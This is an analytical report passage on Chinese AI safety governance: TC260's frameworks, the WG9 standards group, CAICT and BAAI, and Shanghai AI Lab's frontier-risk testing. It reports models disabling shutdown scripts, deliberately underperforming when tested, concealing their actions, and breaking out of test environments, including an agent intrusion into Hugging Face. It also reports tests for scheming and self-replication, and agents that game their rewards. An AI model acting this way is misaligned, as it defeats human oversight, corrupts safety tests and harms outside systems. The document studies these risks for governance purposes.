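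The CAC guided all this work, and some of its own institutions helped with the writing. For version 3.0, TC260 brought together the CAC's data and technology support centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0发布* (2026).

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 described loss of control as a distant possibility. In version 2.0, it added that a model's intelligence might jump suddenly and unexpectedly, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's five basic principles.

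In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, through models that learn and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of this process escape human prediction and control. TC260 still lists scenarios in which AI breaks away from humans among the long-term effects on society. But it now also lists the warning signs much earlier in the document, among ordinary model faults, where developers looking for practical problems are more likely to see them.

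These faults include taking system permissions without authorisation, hiding abilities from testers and refusing users' instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to continue a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

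TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid at all. This is a serious problem for its own requirements, because a 90% pass rate on a question bank is only meaningful if a model behaves in the test as it will in use, and a model that can recognise tests may not. Political questions are probably less affected, since a chatbot would gain little by answering questions about Chinese history differently in a test. But if the CAC ever wants a pass rate for deception or loss of control, it will need a different kind of test.

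### Risk grading and open-weight models

Version 1.0 included only the general idea of sorting AI systems into grades. In version 2.0, TC260 began grading risks by three criteria: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five resulting levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria. The five-level scale appeared in 2.0, a year before 3.0, although OhmyNews counts it among the additions in 3.0.

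The new emphasis in 2026 is on matching safety measures to the level of risk, according to state media outlet CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). That makes sense, because a risk grade is of little use to a company unless it requires the company to do something. TC260 has also been drafting a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. Here Carnegie's prediction seems to be coming true, since an idea from the framework is becoming a standard within about two years.

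However, a new model that almost nobody uses yet would score low on scale, even if it could give real help with a biological weapon. How much this matters depends on how TC260 combines the three criteria. If a very high score on intelligence is enough to put a model in the top level, the low score on scale wouldn't matter, but an average of the three would understate the danger.

Version 1.0 came closest to addressing open-weight models when it warned that a security flaw in a base model can carry over to every model developers build on it. Version 3.0 compares open and closed models directly and criticizes both. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, and its rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. With an open model, other people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair all the copies already in circulation.

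Both criticisms are fair, but for severe risks the one about open models is more serious. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas outside testing can make up for much of what is wrong with a closed model's safeguards. A Chinese committee was also unlikely to be harsher on open models, since China's leading developers have built much of their business on them. Those developers do have a safety argument, which is that security teams can inspect and adapt an open model for defence. For example, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion on its platform after more restricted American models proved less useful.

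The framework also covers much more than a British or American institute would call safety. In version 3.0, TC260 counts some countries' export controls as an AI safety risk because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. One day after the document's release, a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

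Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that wrote version 3.0, told the state media outlet CNR that testing would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The design is sensible, but parts of it don't exist yet. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. This admission deserves more weight than the framework's plans because it comes from within the CAC.

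### WG9 and the planned standard for AI agents

WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, is responsible for turning such ideas into standards. Before the announcement, a group for emerging technologies handled most of the committee's AI work, along with subjects such as quantum computing.

WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, which has its own framework for managing severe risks. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from CNCERT (the national team for cybersecurity emergencies), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. WG9 therefore brings CAICT together with Shanghai AI Lab, the best-known state-backed tester of severe risks, under a committee that the CAC guides. It links technical experts to the regulator better than anything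 China had before, and later proposals for a Chinese safety institute could build on it.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more down to earth. AI Safety in China lists six:

- the classification and grading of AI applications by risk
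- ways to assess how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human companions
- the safety of agents
- safeguards around models
- data security and personal information.

Of the six, only agents and safeguards have much to do with severe risks, and none deals with help for weapons makers. Zhou may get more of what he wants from a revised plan for AI safety standards. TC260 published the first such plan in January 2025 to put Framework 1.0 into practice, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) drew attention to the frontier risks in standards plans of that period. WG9's mandate includes proposing a structured system of standards. A newer framework had already come out when the group started work, and another followed in September 2026, so the plan is now two frameworks out of date.

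Concordia AI is a member of WG9, so it is well placed to report on the group in its newsletter, but it also has an interest in presenting the group as important.

The work has gone furthest on agents. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against them. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. But TC260 also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to step in. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years, and Concordia AI expects a general security framework for agents to come first.

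An appendix to Framework 3.0, as summarised by OhmyNews, adds that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. The article compares these measures to how an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff. The comparison is apt because most of them limit the damage an agent can do without requiring anyone to know its goals.

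China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard. This could be the most important AI safety standard China has produced, because a company could not legally offer an agent that failed it. Its value will depend on the tests. If the standard only requires companies to have a procedure for stopping an agent, they can comply with paperwork. It would produce real evidence about loss of control if it required testers to try to stop the agent during a task and record how often they succeed.

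On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that China had to be particularly watchful for frontier models that get round their test environments and attack real systems outside. A standard that addresses this risk would have to cover developers' internal tests as well as finished products, because the agents in the Hugging Face case escaped before any customer had used them. Chinese standards for AI services have so far concentrated on what reaches the public.

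### What companies have promised through the AIIA

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that the AIIA had organised. They promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, and to test their models, including with red-teaming. They also said they would protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and do research on frontier safety.

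These promises resemble the voluntary commitments of Western developers, but they set no threshold at which a company would hold back a dangerous model. A company could find in its own tests that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon and release it anyway without breaking its promises.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a second set of commitments, this time on agents. AI Safety in China reports the number of signatories but not what they promised. The commitments were in place before the agent OpenClaw spread across China, which gave the AIIA something to build on. The AIIA then began collecting examples of good practice from cloud providers, which many people use to run OpenClaw, and testing the security of their platforms. This may do more for safety than the commitments, because fixing a handful of large platforms is easier than teaching every user to set up an agent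 safely.

Nobody outside the companies appears to check systematically whether they keep either set of promises. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking them, and the AIIA depends on its members' goodwill. CAICT could check some of the promises with its own tests, but nobody else can use the results to hold a signatory to account as long as CAICT publishes them without naming models.

CAICT's July 2025 test of coding models provides a little evidence about the safety commitments, showing that signing them did not guarantee a safe model. All 15 models came from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which had signed seven months earlier, and CAICT rated 11 of the models medium or high risk. This doesn't prove that any of the three companies broke a promise, because they had committed to testing and managing risks, not to achieving a particular grade, and some of the models may be older than the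 commitments.

The commitments may matter more as a step towards standards. Once the largest companies have publicly accepted red-teaming, they will find it harder to argue that a standard requiring it is impractical. But a promise can also make such a standard less likely, if officials decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

### How CAICT ranks loss of control

CAICT also influences this process through its reports, which suggest which risks ministries and companies should deal with first. It has published a long report on AI safety each year since 2023. The December 2024 edition, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), offers companies a practical method for identifying, assessing and responding to risks.

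CAICT's November 2025 report proposes ranking risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are and how mature the underlying technology is. Severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do less harm. Loss of control over a future human-level AI ranks "medium-low" despite its severity, because the technology is immature and the danger is unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China notes that CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

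The ranking is reasonable for a ministry deciding what to work on this year, but less suitable for a danger that takes years to prepare for. If the state waits until the technology is mature before making loss of control a high priority, it may have very little time to develop tests and train people to run them. CAICT's call for preparation partly answers this objection, but ministries will probably give less money and staff to a risk that ranks below chatbot data leaks.

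Some of the report's evidence is also weak. CAICT illustrates the risk that AI might become self-aware with a case of agents talking to each other in a non-human language. But computer programs routinely exchange data in forms that people can't read, and this isn't evidence of self-awareness. The report leaves out biological, chemical and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has publicly stressed their importance.

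CAICT gives a likely reason for these choices. It says foreign safety tests tend to check for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A Chinese company needs to pass the second kind of test to launch its product, and CAICT writes largely for companies.

Later events have weakened CAICT's judgement that loss of control is unlikely in the near term. Ten months after CAICT's report, TC260 described models that had resisted shutdown and broken into real systems. None of these cases amounts to the permanent loss of control over a human-level AI that CAICT had in mind, so its ranking could still be right for that scenario. But milder forms of loss of control now meet two of CAICT's conditions for high priority, since they are already happening and more capable agents will make them more likely.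 An agent that breaks into another company's servers also seems to meet the third condition, severity.

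## What BAAI does in research, testing and expert exchange

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), called Zhiyuan (智源) in Chinese and in some English reports, is a non-profit laboratory that builds AI models and publishes many of them for anyone to use. It has weaker ties to the regulators than CAICT or TC260, and safety is one of its smaller interests. It matters to AI safety mostly because its leaders have warned publicly about losing control of AI, and because it can bring Chinese and foreign scientists together.

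### A city laboratory with company members

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with China's science minister and the city's mayor present. The city and its Haidian district, home to Peking University and Tsinghua, direct it, according to Deng (2018) in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*. The Ministry of Science and Technology also funds it, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, but how much each contributes is unclear. At about the same time, the city and the ministry announced a "Zhiyuan Plan", which called for a joint laboratory to work on basic ethical questions, among other things.

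In 2019, Huanqiu, a state media website, named the universities and companies behind BAAI: Peking University, Tsinghua, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. LabIndex's *BAAI*, an unsourced entry in an online directory, classifies it as a "private non-enterprise unit", a Chinese legal form for non-profits set up with non-state assets. If that is right, BAAI is legally private, although the state provides most or all of its money.

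Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was BAAI's first head and now chairs its board. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman, and Wang Zhongyuan is the current president. In 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government counted more than 160 full-time research and engineering staff and 94 part-time "BAAI scholars". The scholars' programme supports everyone from young scientists to leading experts, and many of them presumably have their main job at a university.

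Huang has described BAAI's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", in an interview summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025). He meant original research, but the description would fit safety testing just as well, because few universities can afford to run the largest models and few companies want to publish their own bad results.

The Beijing city government's published goals for BAAI are to become one of the world's top three AI research institutes within ten years of its founding, and to produce several results with great influence and industrial value. The mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of BAAI's 2025 conference, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

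BAAI has more freedom than CAICT to choose its subjects, but no ministry depends on its findings about safety. CAICT belongs to a ministry that needs CAICT's tests and standards to manage an industry.

### From WuDao to models of the physical world

BAAI became known for its WuDao series of large models in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when few Chinese companies were building anything similar. The city government called WuDao China's first homegrown model on the scale of a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

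BAAI now concentrates on "world models", which learn to predict how physical objects behave. Its WuJie series, launched in June 2025, includes Emu3, which turns text, images and video into the same kind of small units and learns by predicting the next one. *Nature* published the Emu3 research in January 2026. Physis-v0.1, released in June 2026, predicts the next physical state of a scene. BAAI calls it the world's first general world foundation model. *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding* (Zhang, 2026) reports that BAAI expects the whole field to move in this direction, away from making models ever larger.

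The world model's main use is in robots. Wang told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that people can instinctively judge whether an object is fragile or recognise a hazard, while robots often can't. A better world model could therefore prevent accidents. It could also make robots more capable in general, and it wouldn't reveal whether a model deceives its users.

In 2019 BAAI also released Objects365, which it described as the world's largest dataset for detecting objects in pictures. In 2026 it released a neuroscience dataset alongside Brainμ 1.0, a model that reads brain signals from humans, macaques and mice.

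BAAI says it has published over 200 open models, which have been downloaded more than a billion times (press release carried by Barchart, 2026). This experience would help in safety testing, since people who train models know where they tend to fail. But having released these models also gives BAAI a stake in the debate over open-weight models, because a finding that they are dangerous could count against its own releases.

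### What FlagEval measures

FlagEval, BAAI's open-source platform for evaluating large models, mostly measures capabilities, such as how well a language model understands information and reasons with it. "Safety and values" is only one of its categories, so a model's overall result would be a poor guide to its safety.

The category mixes political items with real harms such as help with cyberattacks, and all the examples in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concern what a model writes. Focusing on what a model writes was reasonable for chatbots, but it would miss most of the problems CAICT found in agents in 2026.

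As of October 2024, FlagEval had no tests for loss of control like those of the British institute. It could support them, because testers can add questions to an existing platform more easily than they can build a new one. Tests of agents would need more than new questions, including a closed environment for the agent to act in.

BAAI has also published rankings. In May 2024 it held an event to release evaluation results and presented its system as scientific, authoritative, fair and open. The claim of fairness is hard to accept because BAAI builds models itself, has incubated AI start-ups and counts large AI companies among its founding members. Publishing the platform's code helps because outsiders can check how the scoring works, but they can't check the choice of questions if BAAI keeps some private to prevent cheating.

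### Research on loss of control

The most striking safety paper by a BAAI leader came out in 2021. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Huang wrote with Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab and others, is among the most detailed academic papers in Mandarin to argue that a very capable AI might escape human control. It makes three main arguments:

- It may be hard to specify the right goal. An AI told to make people smile could make them happy, or it could stimulate their facial muscles.
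- AI could become far more capable than humans.
- An AI might behave well only until people can no longer switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

The paper's proposed solutions are weaker than its account of the problem. It suggests making AI easier to interpret by modelling it more closely on the human brain, but neuroscientists are far from being able to read a brain's intentions. It also suggests giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring versions of a system and vary them. An AI that only pretended to have those values would score well too, so this method could produce the treacherous turn the paper warns about. Its other proposals, to standardise parts of AI development and cooperate internationally, are more practical.

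Huang and his co-authors also link loss of control to "autonomous consciousness". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, has argued that an AI doesn't need consciousness to escape control. The disagreement may be partly about words, because "consciousness" can also mean that a system knows what it is and what situation it is in.

Huang still makes this link. At BAAI's June 2026 conference, he returned to a scale of AI development that he had presented there in 2024. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) describes the scale.

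| Level | What AI can do | When | Main risk or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than humans | Past | People misuse it |
| 1 | Thinks better than humans | Now | People give up effort or must learn to trust it rationally |
| 2 | Surpasses humans physically too | Around 2035 | Humans can no longer physically control it |
| 3 | Becomes conscious | No date | "Rise of the machines" |
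| 4 | Becomes self-aware | No date | Humans may become an inferior species |
| 5 | Goes beyond human knowledge and the design of the brain | No date | It may explore the universe alone |

Huang is unusual among chairmen of state-backed laboratories in putting a date on the loss of physical control. But his levels probably place the danger too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a month after his speech had no bodies, and their attack didn't depend on whether they were conscious. A laboratory that planned its safety work around Huang's levels might not prepare for software that acts outside its limits until capable robots exist.

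### FlagSafe and BAAI's university partners

BAAI's recent safety work is more practical. In May 2026 it launched FlagSafe, a safety platform for large models, with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two other Beijing universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three strands of work, in which red teams attack models, blue teams develop defences, and "white box" researchers study a model's inner workings to explain its behaviour.

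The white-box strand may suit BAAI best. Outsiders can't do this research on a closed model without the developer's help, but BAAI has its own models and can use any open-weight one. If researchers could find signs of deception inside a model, they would depend less on its answers, which matters now that some models can detect when they are being tested. It is unclear whether FlagSafe can do this. Its launch shows what BAAI and its partners want to study, but only published tests of named models would show that the platform works.

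BAAI also has at least one project on biological risk. At the June 2026 conference it showed an AI agent that searches for harmful proteins and checks its computer simulations in a laboratory, according to HyperAI's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026). The agent could help biologists recognise a dangerous protein before anyone makes it, but it could also help someone find one to misuse, so controlling who can use it matters as much as making it accurate.

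It is hard to tell how much safety research to credit to BAAI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 leading Chinese groups in frontier safety, most of them in universities. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three relevant papers in about a year. This method can understate BAAI's role because its many part-time scholars may publish BAAI-supported work under their universities' names. Huang himself didn't list BAAI as his affiliation on the 2021 paper.

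### Standards on evaluating large models

By October 2024 BAAI had contributed to at least three Chinese national standards, all still in preparation. Two were for large models, one setting general requirements and the other covering evaluation measures and methods. The third covered how to represent and compress neural networks, which has little to do with safety.

BAAI's most prominent role was at the IEEE, a global engineering association that publishes technical standards. Lin Yonghua, then BAAI's vice-president and chief engineer, chaired an IEEE working group on evaluating large language models. The group's planned standard, P3419, lists safety as one of four principles, along with versatility, intelligence and efficiency. A chair can steer the discussion, but IEEE standards are voluntary, so Chinese regulators don't have to use them.

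In China, BAAI had less say over the standards that matter most to companies. It didn't get the chair or a vice-chair position when TC260 set up its AI safety working group, so it wouldn't set the group's agenda, though it could still contribute as a member or through individual experts.

### The Beijing AI Principles and the 2023 expert committee

BAAI's role as a meeting place began in May 2019, when it issued the *Beijing AI Principles* with Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a group of companies. The 15 principles cover the development, use and governance of AI. Most are general, such as being ethical and controlling risks, but one calls for continued research on the potential risks of human-level AI and superintelligence, and another warns against a malicious AI race. Few official or semi-official documents anywhere discussed superintelligence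 at the time.

The principles contain no tests or penalties, so a company could endorse all 15 without changing any of its products. They were probably valuable because they made long-term risk a respectable subject in Chinese AI policy, years before the first rules on generative AI.

In October 2023 BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab became vice-chairs of the China Cyberspace Security Association's new expert committee on AI security and governance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the committee later published the first state-promoted Chinese-language text collection for AI training. This work has little to do with testing for loss of control.

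### Safety at the annual conference

BAAI's annual conference, held since 2019, is one of the most prestigious AI meetings in China. In 2023 and 2024 it included a forum on AI safety, with speakers such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. They and their Chinese colleagues discussed subjects such as scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check directly) and responsible scaling policies (a developer's commitments to strengthen safeguards as its models become more capable).

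This gave many Chinese researchers and students a chance to hear these ideas from the people who work on them. The June 2026 event was much larger: over 10,000 people attended in person and, by BAAI's count, over five million watched online.

The 2026 conference had 25 forums and covered safety, but its main themes were agents and models of the physical world. Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent modern cryptography, spoke about security for AI agents. He called for stronger ways to confine them and for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as specified. *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that Diffie also spoke with Li Chaozhuo, an AI security researcher at BAAI, and said he was optimistic that humans and AI would come to understand each other better. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system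 learns from rewards, warned that a badly chosen reward can teach the system the wrong behaviour.

Several sessions touched on AI that improves itself, according to *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*, a journalist's account of the event. In its press release, BAAI presented this mainly as a possible source of future progress. Three months later, TC260 warned in its third framework that the same process might escape human control. Both views can be right, but a laboratory that builds models, as BAAI does, is likely to emphasise the progress.

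### The 2024 Beijing dialogue and its red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mostly from China and Western countries. Bengio and Russell started them in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua. BAAI co-hosted the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024. The participants warned that misuse or loss of control could bring "catastrophic or even existential risks", and signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system should:

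- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The fifth line has proved the most relevant. Without it, a regulator could enforce the others only against models that don't mislead testers. TC260's 2026 framework describes models that concealed their abilities from testers. A model that consistently did this to hide a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, would cross the fifth line.

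The statement isn't binding, and its influence on Chinese policy is hard to prove. Later Chinese documents overlap with it in subject, but Chinese officials had already raised some of these ideas before the meeting. At Davos that January, Premier Li Qiang had spoken of red lines to prevent existential risks. TC260's requirements for generative AI, released about two weeks before the meeting, had also touched on several of the same dangers. So the Beijing dialogue can't have introduced these concerns to the Chinese state. It may have strengthened them, because officials could now point to respected Chinese scientists who had the same concerns as their foreign colleagues.

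The dialogues have continued without depending on BAAI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists later meetings in Venice, Shanghai and London. People from BAAI signed the statements from the first three dialogues.

### How close BAAI comes to a safety institute

BAAI meets several conditions for a safety institute. It has state funding and technical staff, has worked on standards, and has taken part in red-teaming with Singapore. Like the British and American institutes, it has no power to regulate.

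BAAI's biggest gap is access to other developers' models. It can test open-weight models, but it has no known mandate to examine a company's closed model before release, and no known agreements like those the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic. Having companies as members might make such agreements easier to reach, but it would also give outsiders a reason to doubt the results, just as CAICT's closeness to industry does.

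BAAI can build models and still do safety testing, since Shanghai AI Lab also builds models and has published tests for severe risks. The more serious problem is that safety work at BAAI competes for staff and computing power with the research that earns BAAI its reputation and fulfils the city's goals. British safety testers don't face this competition because they don't also have to build models.

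*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* concluded that BAAI's most important contribution to safety was probably international cooperation. In 2025, BAAI helped to found a network called CnAISDA. AI Frontiers credits two other members, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, with evaluating models and calls BAAI "a key convener". That role has become harder since March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which may discourage American researchers from working with it.

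BAAI also has influence through its people, though this is hard to measure. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram argues that scientists like Huang are among the most authoritative voices on AI that ordinary Chinese people hear, and that their warnings would mainly affect opinion in China even if they were propaganda for foreigners. People who worked at BAAI have also taken its concerns elsewhere. Zeng Yi, who led its centre for AI ethics and safety when it issued the *Beijing AI Principles*, went on to head Beijing-AISI, the city's safety institute.

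## How Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI test for severe risks

Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI do the testing in China that most resembles the UK AI Security Institute's. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in fields such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and models' ability to act on their own. The two Chinese bodies test for many of the same dangers. Shanghai AI Lab also names the models it tests and has set out in advance how a developer should respond to a bad result, while CAICT usually does neither.

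### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that trains its own models, including the Intern family, and has a separate centre for safe and trustworthy AI. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. The lab's safety work follows what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

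In 2025 the lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks. The project's website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks into four groups according to where the threat comes from:

- Misuse, where outsiders deliberately use a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control, where a model tends to undermine human control or people gradually give up oversight.
- Accidents, where an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement causes a disaster in critical infrastructure.
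- Systemic risks, where AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt, even if no single model is dangerous.

To judge a specific danger, the lab considers where the model is deployed, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code is a bigger worry if criminals can get it and it can reach the open internet.

The framework then sets two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to serious harm. A red line marks an outcome that the lab considers intolerable. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model and how. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both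 until it has reduced the risk enough.

The lab's framework is much more specific than the AIIA's safety commitments, but it binds nobody outside the lab, while companies have at least signed the commitments.

### The first results

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). Eight came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. None crossed a red line. The lab published an update in February 2026.

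| Risk area | What the lab tests | Rating in July 2025 | Change in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles and complete attacks | Green for all models | Harder attacks, plus a method of defence |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in lab protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Yellow for most models | Newer models trying to persuade each other |
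| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, deliberately doing badly in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Effects of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developer's goals | Green for all models | Agents that change through their memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Scarce resources and threats to shut the model down |
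| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No rating | None |

The lab did not rate collusion because that risk depends on how agents interact in society and cannot be judged adequately from one model's abilities. None of the seven areas covers accidents, the third group in the framework.

The label "uncontrolled AI research" is misleading. The 2025 test checked whether a model appears to accept its developers' goals while secretly pursuing a different goal. That is useful to know, but the test didn't measure how well a model can do AI research, so the green rating offers little reassurance about AI that speeds up its own development.

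The self-replication test is closer to British work. The agent has to install a working copy of itself on other machines, including its trained parameters, code and software environment. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, tests the skills involved separately. When the institute ran it on five leading models in the third quarter of 2025, the models did best at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Shanghai AI Lab nevertheless put several reasoning models in the yellow zone. The results may not conflict, because a yellow rating is only a warning and the difficulty of copying depends on how well the target machines are protected. The British institute also cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

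Some of the green ratings probably reflect limited ability more than good behaviour. The lab measured each model's general abilities with 12 benchmarks, two of which tested agents. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on both, scoring 61.2% on GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require tools, and 62.9% on a set of programming-contest problems. Meta's smallest Llama model scored 4.9% and 3.3%. A model that fails almost every agent task is unlikely to manage a cyberattack, whatever its safeguards. The American models tested weren't always their developers' strongest, and the lab describes o4-mini as a small model.

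For part of this work, Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, testing software that the UK AI Security Institute made public in April 2024. Testers can use it to run long conversations, give a model tools and have another model grade the answers. The lab ran its coding, reasoning, maths and knowledge benchmarks on other software, so it presumably used Inspect for the agent tasks. Anyone can download Inspect, so the lab didn't need an agreement with the British institute, but sharing software makes it easier for foreign testers to repeat the lab's work and find out why their results differ.

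According to Zhou's list of publications, the report is by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), and safety institutions abroad have adopted it. The list doesn't include the institutions' names.

### Cyberattacks, from test to rating

Shanghai AI Lab starts from two ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. The model could help a human attacker, making the attack easier or allowing less skilled people to attempt it, or it could carry out the whole attack itself, from finding a target's weaknesses to reaching the final goal.

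The lab tests for the first danger with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These challenges require skills that real attackers need, such as breaking codes and working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The lab tests for the second by having the model analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

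The lab then compares the results with the yellow line. In July 2025 none of the 18 models crossed it, so all were in the green zone. But the lab also noticed that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse in newer models.

Shanghai AI Lab made its tests harder in the February 2026 update. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, the lab's benchmark for autonomous attacks, for a total of 32 separate environments. For capture-the-flag tests, they took challenges from CyBench, a public set, and ran AI agents on a closed system equipped with hacking tools.

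The agents solved easy and medium challenges quickly, and models with stronger reasoning were also better at attacking. But the agents consistently failed challenges that required long-term planning or complicated analysis of a program. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at finding their own mistakes and trying a different approach.

These limits may have disappeared quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the update. The lab hadn't tested those agents, so its findings may have been right for the models it did test, but they were no longer a good guide to what the strongest models could do.

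### The February 2026 update

Version 1.5 of the lab's report, which seems to be the latest edition, covers 13 models, all available by 31 January 2026. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max. The others include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The lab finished the report about two weeks after the cut-off, which is fast for tests this complicated.

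No model is on both the 2025 and 2026 lists, so comparing the two editions can't show whether a particular model became safer. The overview table in the 2026 edition also leaves out the zones, which makes it much less useful to a regulator, who would want to know whether GPT-5.2 or GLM-4.7 had crossed a yellow line.

The most worrying new result comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that dishonesty could spread to unrelated subjects when just 1% to 5% of the data used to adjust a model was bad. Reducing the share of bad data made the models only slightly more honest. A company that releases an open-weight model can check its own training data, but not the data that thousands of users feed into their own copies. Someone who adapts a model for an ordinary business task could therefore make it deceptive by accident.

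The lab also tested agents that save memories and build their own tools. Some learned unsafe shortcuts, such as getting a reward without doing the task properly, and reused unsafe tools. Safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. But agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

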